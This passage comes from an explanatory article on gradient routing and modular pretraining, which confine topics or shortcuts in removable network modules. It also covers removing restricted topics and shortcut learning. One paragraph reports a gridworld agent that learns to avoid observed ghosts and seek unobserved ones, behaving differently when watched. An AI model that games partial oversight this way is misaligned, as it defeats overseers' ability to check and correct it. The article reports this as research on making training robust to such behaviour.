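The explanation holds only if the chosen region stays active on unlabelled examples. A related design, DEMix, gives each kind of text its own module and activates only one at a time. When some of the forest stories were unlabelled, DEMix's general module had to learn them alone, and deleting the forest module didn't remove the topic.

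The experiment closest to removing a shortcut uses an agent on a five-by-five grid that contains a diamond and a ghost. The designer wants the agent to go to the diamond, but the training signal identifies the square it reached only in some episodes, and the agent can detect which squares are observed. Baseline training penalized the agent for reaching an observed ghost and rewarded it for reaching any other target. The agent learned to avoid observed ghosts and seek nearby unobserved ones, a rule that scores perfectly in training.

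With routing, observed episodes updated either a diamond module or a ghost module, depending on where the agent ended up, and unobserved episodes updated the network normally. Cloud and colleagues then used the diamond module alone. With 5% of squares under observation, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many squares observed. They call the setting simplistic and note that the method works only if the network still behaves coherently after losing a module.

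### Larger models and missing labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested absorption more directly by training a model on stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer for Spanish. Labelled Spanish text could update only these reserved parameters. For some of the English text, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. All other text trained the whole network.

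In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the researchers deleted the reserved parameters, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, only 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had reached the rest of the network. This share fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

They also measured which parameters each text would change if no masks were applied. Spanish text mostly changed the Spanish parameters, as absorption predicts. The general parameters responded only slightly more to English than to Spanish, so the evidence is clearer for the Spanish parameters than for the general ones. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size.

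One experiment trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and routed what it learned from biology articles into one part of the network, which could then be removed. Other articles also contain some biology, so it was impossible to label all of it. At any given level of performance on other subjects, routing removed more biology than leaving biology articles out of the training data, and more than a stricter filter that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Routing slowed general learning by about as much as a 5% cut in computation. The model needed 350 steps of further training to recover the biology, the same as after the stricter filter, compared with 50 steps after a conventional method that tries to erase knowledge after training.

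*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to several removable modules and models of up to 5 billion parameters, to give trusted users capabilities that other users don't get. Each layer has a large core module and a small module for each restricted topic, and the text's topic label determines which small module is active. On restricted text, training always updates the topic's module and also updates the core with a set probability, which was 0.3 or 0.5 in the main experiments. A higher probability improves the model's knowledge of the topic but confines that knowledge to the module less well.

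A model's score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. On children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on topics whose module was active, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. In one configuration, it scored 0.61 on a topic whose module had been deleted, compared with 0.65 for a model trained with that topic filtered out. A model that has never seen a topic can still score this high because it learns much of what it needs from other stories.

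An 800-million-parameter model gave similar results when the restricted topics were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Routing continued to match filtering closely as models grew to 5 billion parameters. When some of the data had no topic labels, routing removed the topics far better than filtering did.

### Grass is not a separate topic

Spanish and virology mostly appear in their own texts, but a shortcut usually appears in the same examples as the core feature. A photograph of a cow on grass contains both the core feature (the cow) and the shortcut (the grass), so sending the whole photograph to one module doesn't separate them. The language-model experiments are therefore evidence that routing can confine a topic, but they don't test whether it can confine a spurious correlation.

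An engineer could try this by training the core module on the earlier balanced set of 100 examples, with the context module switched off, and then using the other 900 to update only the context module. The core module would learn 1.386c and keep its 80% accuracy on the reversed test after the context module was deleted. If the context module were left on for the 100 balanced examples, the core module would learn to cancel its output.

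With complete labels, though, the core module learns nothing it wouldn't have learned from the 100 balanced examples alone. Only absorption could make this method better than discarding data, by letting the core module learn from unlabelled photographs while the context module handled the grass. Someone would still have to identify the shortcut in enough examples to start the process.

### Trying to do without a named shortcut

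Clark and colleagues leave the automatic detection of shortcuts to future work. In the two-feature example, an auxiliary module that receives both features and starts from zero can't isolate the shortcut by training on the label and stopping early. Stopping early is meant to leave the module with only the easiest feature, but its weights on c and s grow together. The weight on s is larger, and its lead grows towards 1.558 during gradient descent without ever exceeding it. The main module learns whatever remains, and s always outweighs c in that remainder, so the main module follows the shortcut no matter when the auxiliary module stops.

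The idea is more promising when the core feature takes much longer to learn than the spurious one. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task, a network stopped early would rely almost entirely on the spurious third number, so it could serve as the frozen module without anyone having to identify that number as spurious. But if the core feature were the easier one to learn, the same procedure would teach the main module to ignore it.

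Tsoy and Konstantinov tried changes to training that don't refer to the shortcut. They retrained three of their networks on skewed pictures, multiplying or dividing the learning rate by three, or the penalty on large weights by ten, in one block or two neighbouring ones. They also tried freezing all but one block for most of the training. Their measures of encoding and forgetting helped predict which changes to the learning rate and which choices of frozen blocks would reduce the damage, but not which changes to the penalty would. Because the best choice depended on the dataset and the network, they doubt that a general recipe exists. Calculating the measures also requires a clean version of the training data, which an engineer could use to train the network instead.
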